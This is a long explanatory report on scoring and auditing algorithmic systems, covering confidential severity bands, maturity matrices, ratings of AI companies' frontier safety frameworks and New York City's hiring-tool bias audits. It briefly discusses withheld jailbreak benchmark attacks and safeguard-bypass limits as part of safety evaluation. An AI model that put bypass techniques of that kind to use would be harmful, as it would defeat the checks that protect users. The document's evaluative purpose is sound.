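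A grade should therefore come with the version of the rules behind it. Eticas records the version of its classification for each audit. The email example used version 2.0.0, and version 3.0.0 has since broadened and renamed the risk. But a version number doesn't help readers much if they can't see what the bands were.

### Secret thresholds

Eticas keeps most of its thresholds confidential. Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose them for the email example and argue that one complete case is enough to show that the method works. The example shows that the steps fit together, but not that the other thresholds are reasonable. They have run the full procedure on benchmark data for only two of the method's five dimensions, privacy and fairness.

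Eticas openly declares its commercial interest. It benefits if others adopt its free vocabulary and then need to pay for the thresholds. It says it withholds the thresholds because they belong to its accumulated practice, and it doesn't argue that publishing them would help companies cheat.

Preventing cheating is a good reason to keep test questions secret, such as the names and CVs in a pre-registered test. Wang and colleagues keep their newly generated prompts private so that developers can't train models to pass. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withhold their attacks for the same reason and because criminals could copy them, but they keep the underlying evidence so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine it.

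The argument is much weaker for thresholds. A vendor that knew the top band started at 60% could aim for 59%, but without the prompts it could get there only by making the tool leak less. AILuminate combines public grade thresholds with a secret set of official test prompts, and Eticas could do the same.

As long as the thresholds are secret, outsiders can't check whether Eticas treats all its clients alike. They also can't compare its grades with other firms' grades. Galdon Clavell and colleagues hope that shared names for risks and mechanisms will make audits by different firms comparable "at the conceptual level". This would help readers see whether two firms had tested for the same thing. But another firm could still give the same GPT-4 results a D if it started its top band at 90%.

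Publication also makes mistakes easier to find. The May draft's argument against averages gives the mean of 5, 1, 1 and 1 as 1.4, when it is 2. This error affects no grades, and any reader can spot it. But a mistake in a confidential severity band could affect every audit that used the band, and clients would have no way to notice. If Eticas wants to keep its bands confidential, it could at least let an independent reviewer inspect them and check a sample of its grades.

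## Scoring an organisation's practices

The severity grades for GPT-4-0314 started from counts of leaked addresses. In a process audit, most of the evidence is documents and people's accounts of their own work. If the vendor of the CV tool tells the auditor that it considered fairness from the start, she has to decide how much credit that claim deserves.

### Whom to ask, and about what

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have published a full set of materials for this kind of scoring. The auditor first finds the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities the system affects. For the CV tool, the end-users are the recruiters and the affected community is the applicants.

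She then draws up a responsibility matrix, a table with a row for each role and a column for each stage of the system's life, from deciding its purpose to monitoring it in use. Each cell records how involved that role was at that stage, which helps her decide whom to question about what. She may also find problems before she starts rating, such as that nobody was responsible for monitoring the CV tool.

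The interview questions depend on the interviewee's role and the stage. Leaders say whether they formally assessed the system's value and which non-AI alternatives they considered. Deployers explain how they would know when to go back to an earlier version, and end-users explain how they use the system's output to make a decision. The auditor also collects data, code, models and documents.

### The maturity matrix

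A maturity matrix describes several levels of practice so that an assessor can say which level an organisation has reached. Kim and colleagues use four: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Their matrix has 41 subcategories, and the auditor gives each one two ratings, for a total of 82, using the interviews to rate the process and the collected material to rate the outcome.

One subcategory, organisational feasibility, concerns whether the system suits the way the organisation works. It is scored on both process and outcome, and a team could do well on the first but poorly on the second. On process, a lagging team "has not considered how the task being solved is accomplished today". A basic team has considered this and taken some steps to understand it, and an intermediate or industry-leading team also has approval for the way the system will fit in. On outcome, a system is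 lagging if the existing way of working is better in every relevant respect, and industry-leading if the system fits the organisation's best practices and business model.

"Outcome" has a broad meaning here. For monitoring, the process rating depends on whether the team has thought about how to monitor the system, and the outcome rating depends on whether a good monitoring system exists. Neither rating shows how often the CV tool treats applicants unfairly. The auditor would still need something like the paired CVs to measure that.

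The auditor also uses the matrix to make recommendations. If a subcategory is lagging, the auditor tells the organisation what to do next, based on the matrix's description of the basic level. The advice is specific, but it also shows the organisation what to say in the next round of interviews.

### From 82 ratings to one verdict

The auditor gives the whole system one of four verdicts, with wording adapted from financial auditing:

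1. She did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. She had enough access, and it falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. It meets baseline expectations, but she lacks evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice and the industry's most advanced standards.

Under the appendix's rule, the auditor first gives each group of stages, such as testing and validation, one of the same four verdicts. If she lacks the access to rate one or more subcategories, the group gets verdict 1. Otherwise, it gets verdict 2 if any rating is lagging, verdict 3 if none is lagging but at least one is basic, and verdict 4 if every rating is intermediate or better. The system as a whole then gets the lowest verdict of any group.

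Kim and colleagues meant the subcategories to have equal weight, so under this rule any one of them can decide the verdict. A vendor with 81 industry-leading ratings and no accessible record of its modelling decisions would get verdict 2, the same as a vendor lagging on everything. Like Eticas's rule for subcategory grades, this prevents good results from hiding a bad one. But the verdict doesn't show how much is wrong, so readers also need the individual ratings, which the report template includes.

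An "inadequate access" verdict is useful because a company could otherwise withhold whatever would count against it. But a company that expects a lagging rating might withhold evidence to get this verdict instead, because it sounds less damaging than falling short of the baseline. The auditor should therefore report what she asked for and did not get.

### Two pilots and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already taken it out of service. They interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The project team had not properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking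 for".

The second was a process for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing its AI system. Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people there. One user wanted to know the model's later effects but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and the same user found it hard to answer questions about work done long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that auditors with limited resources may be most useful early, when people still remember their decisions and can easily change them.

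These are serious problems, but the pilots are a weak test of the framework. The interviews about the tagging tool helped shape the matrix, so only the housing system was a new case. The researchers carried out the assessments themselves and did not compare their method with another. They acknowledge that earlier research had found similar problems. They also interviewed nobody from the communities the systems affected.

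The largest gap is on the outcome side. The researchers did not collect the two systems' underlying data, performance records or documentation, so they left half of the matrix largely untested. If they had applied their own rule strictly, both systems would have received verdict 1.

They also interviewed six experts, who mostly found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. But the experts were judging it from a ten-minute presentation and had not used it. One called it too high-level, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

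### Scores for frontier safety frameworks

Outsiders who can't interview a developer's staff can still score what it publishes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, did this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They assessed the documents in which 12 companies explain their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

One assessment of AI companies used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. A company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means that the company's document doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means that it meets the highest possible standard. One criterion is whether the company has described the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta got 75% for listing specific catastrophes that it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred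 to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all 12 | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
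| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. The last column shows the score a company would get by copying the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. On paper, that company would score three times the median.

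All 12 companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and seven scored 0% on internal audit. No company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

Some of the promised outside reviews cover only procedure. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit because it committed to a third-party review about once a year, although its policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had run every required test on time without considering whether those tests would detect a dangerous model.

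G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, got 90% on the same criterion for annual external audits of compliance and a promise to seek expert advice. Yet its internal audits got only 25%, on the grounds that checking compliance doesn't show whether the controls work. That objection applies equally to the external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

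Scores like these go out of date when a company rewrites its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the document on which its 34% score was based. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. The promises applied if systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

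The index gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, which sounds much better than the 34% from Stelling and colleagues, although both assessments used the same four headings. Much of the difference probably comes from the scales, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a benchmark that no AI company yet meets.

### Process, outcome and remediation indicators

An organisation can also track its practices with indicators that it updates regularly. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (Meng, 2026) analyses guidance on AI and children from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, and proposes at least three kinds of indicator for every requirement.

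| Kind | Example from Meng | Equivalent for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Coverage of child rights impact assessments | Share of monthly updates that the vendor tests with paired CVs before release |
| Outcome | Rate of adverse events | Gap between groups in the share of suitable applicants who get a call |
| Remediation | Rate at which problems recur | Share of corrected faults that return within six months |

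Each indicator needs a data source, a frequency and a baseline. For the gap in calls, the vendor might use the retailer's telephone records, count once a month and compare the counts with those from the year before the retailer adopted the tool. Without the baseline, nobody could tell whether the tool had made hiring more or less fair.

An indicator of one kind can mislead without the others. Suppose the vendor tests every update, but suitable applicants with foreign names are still 15 percentage points less likely to get a call, and 40% of corrected faults return. The process indicator is 100%, but the other two suggest that the tests miss something important and that the corrections don't last. Outcome indicators can also mislead, because a rate of adverse events can fall simply because people stop reporting them.

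Meng worked only from texts and did not try the indicators in an organisation. The study's scoring exercise used software to rate 353 sentences of the UNICEF guidance from 1 to 5 for gaps in evidence, mechanisms, governance and indicators. The equally weighted average of these four ratings gives a gap score for each of the guidance's ten requirements.

### Agreement between raters

A score is of little use if another competent rater would have given a different one. In the process row for organisational feasibility, the industry-leading description repeats, word for word, the first sentence of the intermediate description, which adds only that there is some room for improvement, for example by asking more people. An auditor can nearly always think of one more person to ask, so two auditors could easily choose different levels.

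Three of the six experts told Kim and colleagues that assessors' inconsistent judgements or differing skills could cause errors, and one thought the errors could be "quite severe". Two of the researchers compared the themes they had each found in three interview transcripts and largely agreed. Kim and colleagues report no such comparison for the maturity ratings.

The rule for the overall verdict makes this more serious. Suppose a system deserves at least a basic rating in all 82 places, but the auditor wrongly gives a lagging rating 1% of the time. If her errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁸², or about 56%, and a single error reduces the verdict to 2. Two auditors should therefore rate the evidence separately before they discuss it, and any lagging rating that decides the verdict should be checked again.

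An average is less sensitive to a single error. If Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria all had the same weight, raising one from 25% ("partially addressed") to 50% ("moderately addressed") would add about 0.4 points to the overall score. Three such changes would still be enough to reverse the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

In that study, one researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This should make the scores consistent, but it doesn't show how closely independent raters would have agreed. Stelling and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge them.

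The Future of Life Institute averages the grades from seven expert reviewers and keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company with a C received seven Cs or a mixture of As and Fs.

Meng measured agreement between three "coders" that were strict, moderate and lenient versions of the same rule-based program. Agreement was almost perfect, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.93 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that changing the program's thresholds made little difference, but it can't show that an expert reading the same sentences would agree.

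### How weights change a ranking

Equal weights are still a judgement about what matters. In the scores from Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on governance counting for 25%. If governance counted for 10% and the other three groups for 30% each, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 31%, without any change in the companies' policies.

Meng tested this more systematically by recalculating the gap scores with 5,000 random sets of weights. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.56 between the new rankings and the original. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.56 means that about 10 pairs changed order. Meng calls this moderate stability, but it is too little to justify spending money on the third-ranked requirement before the fifth.

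A published ranking should come with a test like this. Readers of the Future of Life Institute's index can't run such a test themselves, because its reviewers may each choose their own weights.

Someone also has to check that the priorities follow from the scores. Meng sorts the requirements into three priority groups, the lowest of which is for gap scores below 3. No requirement scored below 3.66, so that group should be empty, but Meng puts three requirements in it. One of them, on children's skills, has the second-largest gap of all, so an agency that followed the list would neglect one of its worst problems.

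### Paperwork and practice

Scores based on documents reward companies for what they write. Stelling and colleagues warn that they assess whether a commitment exists and can't judge its quality. They give lower scores for "may" than for "will", which is reasonable because nobody can hold a company to "may". But a company could raise its score just by replacing "may" with "will".

Companies also break written promises. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The index concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Other companies may do more than they publish, and would score too low if judged only on their published documents.

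Interviews can reveal some of this, because a developer may admit that nobody follows the procedure. But employees have reasons to describe their work favourably, and Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assessments for show. An auditor can guard against this by checking a sample of records. If the vendor of the CV tool says that it tests every update, she can pick three updates herself and ask for the test logs, with their original dates.

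### From good process to good outcomes

Even an accurate score of an organisation's practices helps applicants only if better practices lead to better systems. Kim and colleagues assume this. Stelling and colleagues state the same assumption when they suggest that adopting the best existing commitments could make AI substantially safer.

Meng checked the scores against how often three other documents, including the EU's AI Act, discussed auditing and accountability for each requirement. The correlations were weak, at 0.21 for readiness to implement a requirement and 0.40 for the gap score. Stronger correlations would not have settled whether the scores were valid, because Meng was comparing one set of texts with another.

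The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison between companies' grades for safety frameworks and for current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks and serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades in both. But Meta got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms, while the Chinese company Z.ai, which has published no framework, got a D- for frameworks and a C- for current harms. Nine companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the same reviewers gave both sets of grades. The leading companies may also do well on both because they can afford large safety teams.

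Kim and colleagues describe a better test, in which researchers would randomly assign organisations to use the framework or carry on as before, help the first group follow the recommendations, and measure over several years whether their AI systems improved. Such a study would also help show whether audits get problems fixed. Until such evidence exists, auditors should report scores for practice separately from test results, so that a vendor can't offset a 6-point gap between matched CVs with good marks for documentation.

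## A metric fixed by law: New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law requires a yearly "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules prescribe the formulas auditors use to measure outcomes. Unlike the criterion audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, the city's audit requires little more than these calculations.

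### Who needs an audit and what they publish

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to assess people for a job or promotion at an office in the city, or for a remote job attached to such an office. The employer is responsible for the audit even if it rents the tool from a vendor, although the vendor may arrange the audit.

The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists three ways to meet this condition: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The retailer with the CV tool would be covered if it hired in New York, because it phones only applicants who score above 70. A competitor that used the same tool but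 gave the score 40% of the weight and work experience 45% would not need an audit.

The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. If the last audit is more than a year old, the employer has to stop using the tool.

Employers must post a summary of the results on the employment section of their websites. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

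### The three formulas

Some tools select applicants or sort them into classes, and others score them. The rule has a rate for each:

- **Selection rate** = people in a group whom the employer or tool selects ÷ people in that group who applied
- **Scoring rate** = people in a group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ people in that group with a score
- **Impact ratio** = a group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

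The auditor calculates these for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal gaps that the simpler comparisons miss. In one of the rule's worked examples, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group is below 0.84, but Native American or Alaska Native women are at 0.79. There were only 17 applicants in that group, and 7 moved forward. If an eighth had, the group's ratio would have been 0.90.

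The same example contains a mistake. One table shows 204 successful Hispanic applicants out of 408, a rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.97. Another table lists Hispanic men and women separately, and their totals add up to 172 out of 395, a rate of 44% and a ratio of 0.84. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because the first table has 13 more applicants but 32 more successes. Readers can find the error only because the city published the counts.

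A more serious weakness of the scoring rate is that employers seldom use the median as their cut-off. Before the city adopted the rule, the auditing firm Holistic AI warned in a comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that scores with two peaks could make the metric misleading. Suppose half the men score around 90 and half around 20, while half the women score around 55 and half around 45. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the median is about 50, half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is 1. But with a cut-off of 70, the retailer's recruiters would phone half the men and none of the women.

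### The four-fifths guideline and a significance test

American employers usually judge an impact ratio by the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. An employer can justify a lower ratio if the method is relevant to the job, and a court may still find discrimination when the ratio is higher.

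Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The selection rates are 60/200 = 30% and 33/150 = 22%, so the impact ratio for women is 22/30 = 0.73. This is below the guideline, but if the tool had selected three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

A two-proportion test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of the common selection rate would be 93 out of 350, or 26.6%. The difference between the two rates would then have a standard error of √(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/200 + 1/150)), or about 4.77 percentage points. Dividing the observed gap of 8 points by this standard error gives z ≈ 1.68. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09), so the gap isn't statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

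| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 (30%) | 33 of 150 (22%) | 0.73 | 1.68 | 0.09 |
| 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 330 of 1,500 (22%) | 0.73 | 5.30 | Below 0.000001 |
| 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 390 of 1,500 (26%) | 0.87 | 2.60 | 0.009 |

With ten times as many people and the same rates, the ratio stays the same, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. In the last row, the tool meets the guideline even though the gap is statistically significant. An auditor should report both the ratio and the test result, because the ratio measures the size of the gap and the test measures how unlikely a gap at least that large would be if there were no underlying difference.

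The city requires only the ratio. It lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the agency has no specific requirement for statistical significance.

The city also sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might violate other laws against discrimination. But *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. If federal agencies act on the memo, employers may worry less about a low ratio.

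### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio doesn't account for who is suitable for the job. Suppose the retailer needs forklift drivers, and 40% of the men who apply have a licence but only 20% of the women. A tool that selected exactly the licence-holders would have a ratio of 0.5. Whether that is fair depends on whether the job requires a licence on the first day. For this reason, one comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objects that the audit equates bias with any difference between groups. The paired CVs avoid this problem because the qualifications in each pair are identical.

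A tool can also make bad decisions and still have a perfect ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 of each are suitable, and the tool selects 40 of each, so the ratio is 1. If all the selected men are suitable but only 20 of the selected women are, the tool has missed half of the suitable women. An auditor would need error rates for each group to find this out, and the city doesn't require them.

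The audit doesn't cover age or disability either. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, reached its first settlement over bias in hiring software. The software had automatically rejected older applicants, which it could have done even with perfect ratios for sex and race.

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary includes the reason and the group's numbers. This is meant to avoid ratios based on a handful of people, but a percentage is a poor way to do that. In another of the rule's examples, a group of four can't be left out because it makes up 2.4% of the 168 applicants. In a dataset of 100,000 people, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable ratio.

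Finally, a scoring rate doesn't measure what recruiters do with the scores. A recruiter who sees a man and a woman with 75 points each may still phone the man first. Employers also don't have to publish impact ratios for recruiters working without a tool, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a human would have treated her group better or worse.

### Whose data the auditor uses

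The audit normally uses historical data from real use of the tool. This data can come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data across employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose the CV tool selects 30 of the retailer's 100 male applicants but only 15 of its 100 female applicants, a ratio of 0.5. At the vendor's other customers, it selects 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women. In the pooled data, the rates are 30% for men and 28.5% for women, so the retailer can publish a ratio of 0.95.

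In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several employers appeared to have published results from the same analysis without saying so.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data, for which the city has set no requirements. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every large group a ratio close to 1, whatever the real tool does, so these audits provide no evidence about the tool.

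Missing data is more common. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were known. Auditors are not allowed to fill the gaps by guessing people's race or sex, for example from their names.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much people with missing demographic data could change the ratio. In the hiring example, suppose the tool had also assessed 50 people of unknown sex, all of whom were women. If it had selected none of them, the women's rate would be 33/200 = 16.5%, and the ratio 0.55. If it had selected all 50, the rate would be 83/200 = 41.5%, and the ratio 1.38. The men's rate stays at 30% in both cases because Gerchick and colleagues hold the comparison group's rate constant.

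In the real audits, 70% of the ratios for which they could do this calculation might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Employers could narrow the range by publishing how many of these applicants the tool selected. In the example, if it had selected 12 of the 50, the ratio would be between 0.59 and 0.93.

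### The published ratios

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found 13 different audit reports in late 2023, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies counted. A full audit has 23 categories, and a single low ratio puts it in the 53%. Many categories are also small, and the auditor divides by the highest rate, which may be high by chance. A low ratio in a small category is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove discrimination. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men with women alone.

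Employers may also hide bad results. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website, but they couldn't establish why. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Several also thought many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths guideline.

This would be rational, because employers have a financial reason not to publish the ratios. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year-long violation, while a discrimination lawsuit that used the published ratios as evidence could cost much more.

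Auditors don't even apply the formula uniformly. A group's rate divided by the highest rate can't be more than 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. If one auditor ignores a small group with a rate of 60% and divides by the next highest rate, 50%, the small group gets a ratio of 1.2. A group with a rate of 42% gets 0.84 from this auditor but 0.70 from one who follows the formula, so the choice of comparison group can move a result across the four-fifths line.

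### Why a missing report is not proof of a breach

Wright and colleagues also tried to find out how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had reports. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

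The missing reports don't establish that 95% of employers broke the law, because a report can be missing for several reasons. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and kept it secret, or posted it where the students didn't look. A notice may be missing because the employer emails notices to applicants.

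Only some of these explanations would mean the employer had broken the law, and an outsider can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count employers that had published something but couldn't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knew how many employers the law covered. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

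This is hard to check. On its website, the competitor that gives the CV tool 40% of the weight would look the same as an employer hiding a bad audit. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to see how the competitor's recruiters use the score, which an applicant can't do.

### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could investigate, but an audit by the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

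Seventeen potential problems don't mean that 17 companies broke the law, since one company can have several. The comparison is more informative about the reviewers than about the companies. DCWP didn't use its formal workbook for such investigations, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, though it could have. All 32 companies had published something, so the review provides no information about employers that published no audit.

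DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and these often didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's telephone helpline, 75% were misrouted. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under this law and would benefit from stricter enforcement. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they never learn that a tool scored them.

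DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of published audits, including demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

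Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no powers to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff later concluded that DCWP may enforce the law proactively. DCWP's review of the 32 companies shows that it can at least check what employers publish. It may have more difficulty with an employer that publishes nothing and says the law doesn't cover it.

DCWP has since become more active in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, described more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. DCWP enforces many laws, so this doesn't show that it has begun to pursue employers over hiring tools.

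### The case for a crude number

The impact ratio is easy to calculate, applies to any tool that selects or scores people, and requires no access to the model. Because the rule requires audits to report the counts as well as the result, outsiders can check the arithmetic, which they couldn't do with a maturity rating or a confidential severity band. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the stated selection rate didn't match the reported numbers of applicants and people selected.

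Having to calculate the ratio may also make an employer think about its tool. Wright and colleagues consider this the most likely way for the law to change the industry. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. They don't know whether this reduced discrimination, because the people who replaced the tool may be more or less biased than it was.

But an employer can comply fully without learning whether its tool is fair. The retailer could commission an audit each year, contribute its applicants' data to the vendor's pool, publish a ratio of 0.95 and never discover that its own ratio is 0.5. Some readers would take the published figure as evidence that the tool is fair. One auditor explicitly marked tools as having "passed", even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had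 failed a tool in any respect.

Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would give the audit consequences, but on its own it could make the evidence worse. A retailer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 could fix the tool, but it could also pool data to hide the problem or give the score less weight until the law no longer applied. The city would need to close both loopholes before setting a minimum.

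The law could start by covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Both studies also recommend a central register of audits, so that outsiders don't have to search hundreds of websites and employers can't quietly replace an old report. The retailer's entry should give the selection rates for its own warehouse applicants at its actual cut-off of 70, alongside the vendor's pooled figures.

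## Sampling error and the number of tests an audit needs

An auditor who tests the CV tool with 500 pairs of CVs is judging a tool that may score hundreds of thousands of applicants. The pairs are her sample, and the applicants her conclusion covers are the population. Even if she chooses the sample carefully, the tool can by chance perform better or worse on it than on the population.

Financial auditors have the same problem, because they seldom check every transaction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, distinguishes two kinds of risk. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by testing every item, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers every other way of getting the conclusion wrong, such as choosing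 an unsuitable test or overlooking an error in a document. Statistical formulas can quantify only sampling risk.

### False alarms and missed failures

A false alarm is a finding that a system fails a criterion it actually meets. A missed failure occurs when the auditor passes a system that should have failed. Power is the probability that a test detects a failure of a given size. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.

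The paired CVs showed an average gap of 6 points, against a limit of 2. If the gaps in individual pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 500 pairs has a standard error of 20/√500, or about 0.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4.2 to 7.8 points, entirely above the limit, so bad luck in choosing the CVs is a poor explanation for the result. With only 50 pairs, the interval would run from less than 1 point to more than 11, and the tool might well be within the limit.

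The auditor also needs a rule for unclear results. She could fail the tool only if a result at least as bad as hers would occur less than 5% of the time with a true gap of 2 points. This keeps false alarms to at most 5%, but if the true gap is 4 points, she has a 72% chance of detecting the failure with 500 pairs and a 17% chance with 50. A vendor with a biased tool would therefore prefer a small test. The auditor can reverse this incentive by passing the tool only if the whole confidence interval is within the limit, because a smaller sample then makes passing harder.

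Comparing two systems can take even more tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a developer that claims to have cut a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. A test with 80% power to detect this improvement needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. A test using AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, has about 23% power.

### What a clean record shows

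When auditors test for failures that should almost never happen, they often find none. This result puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

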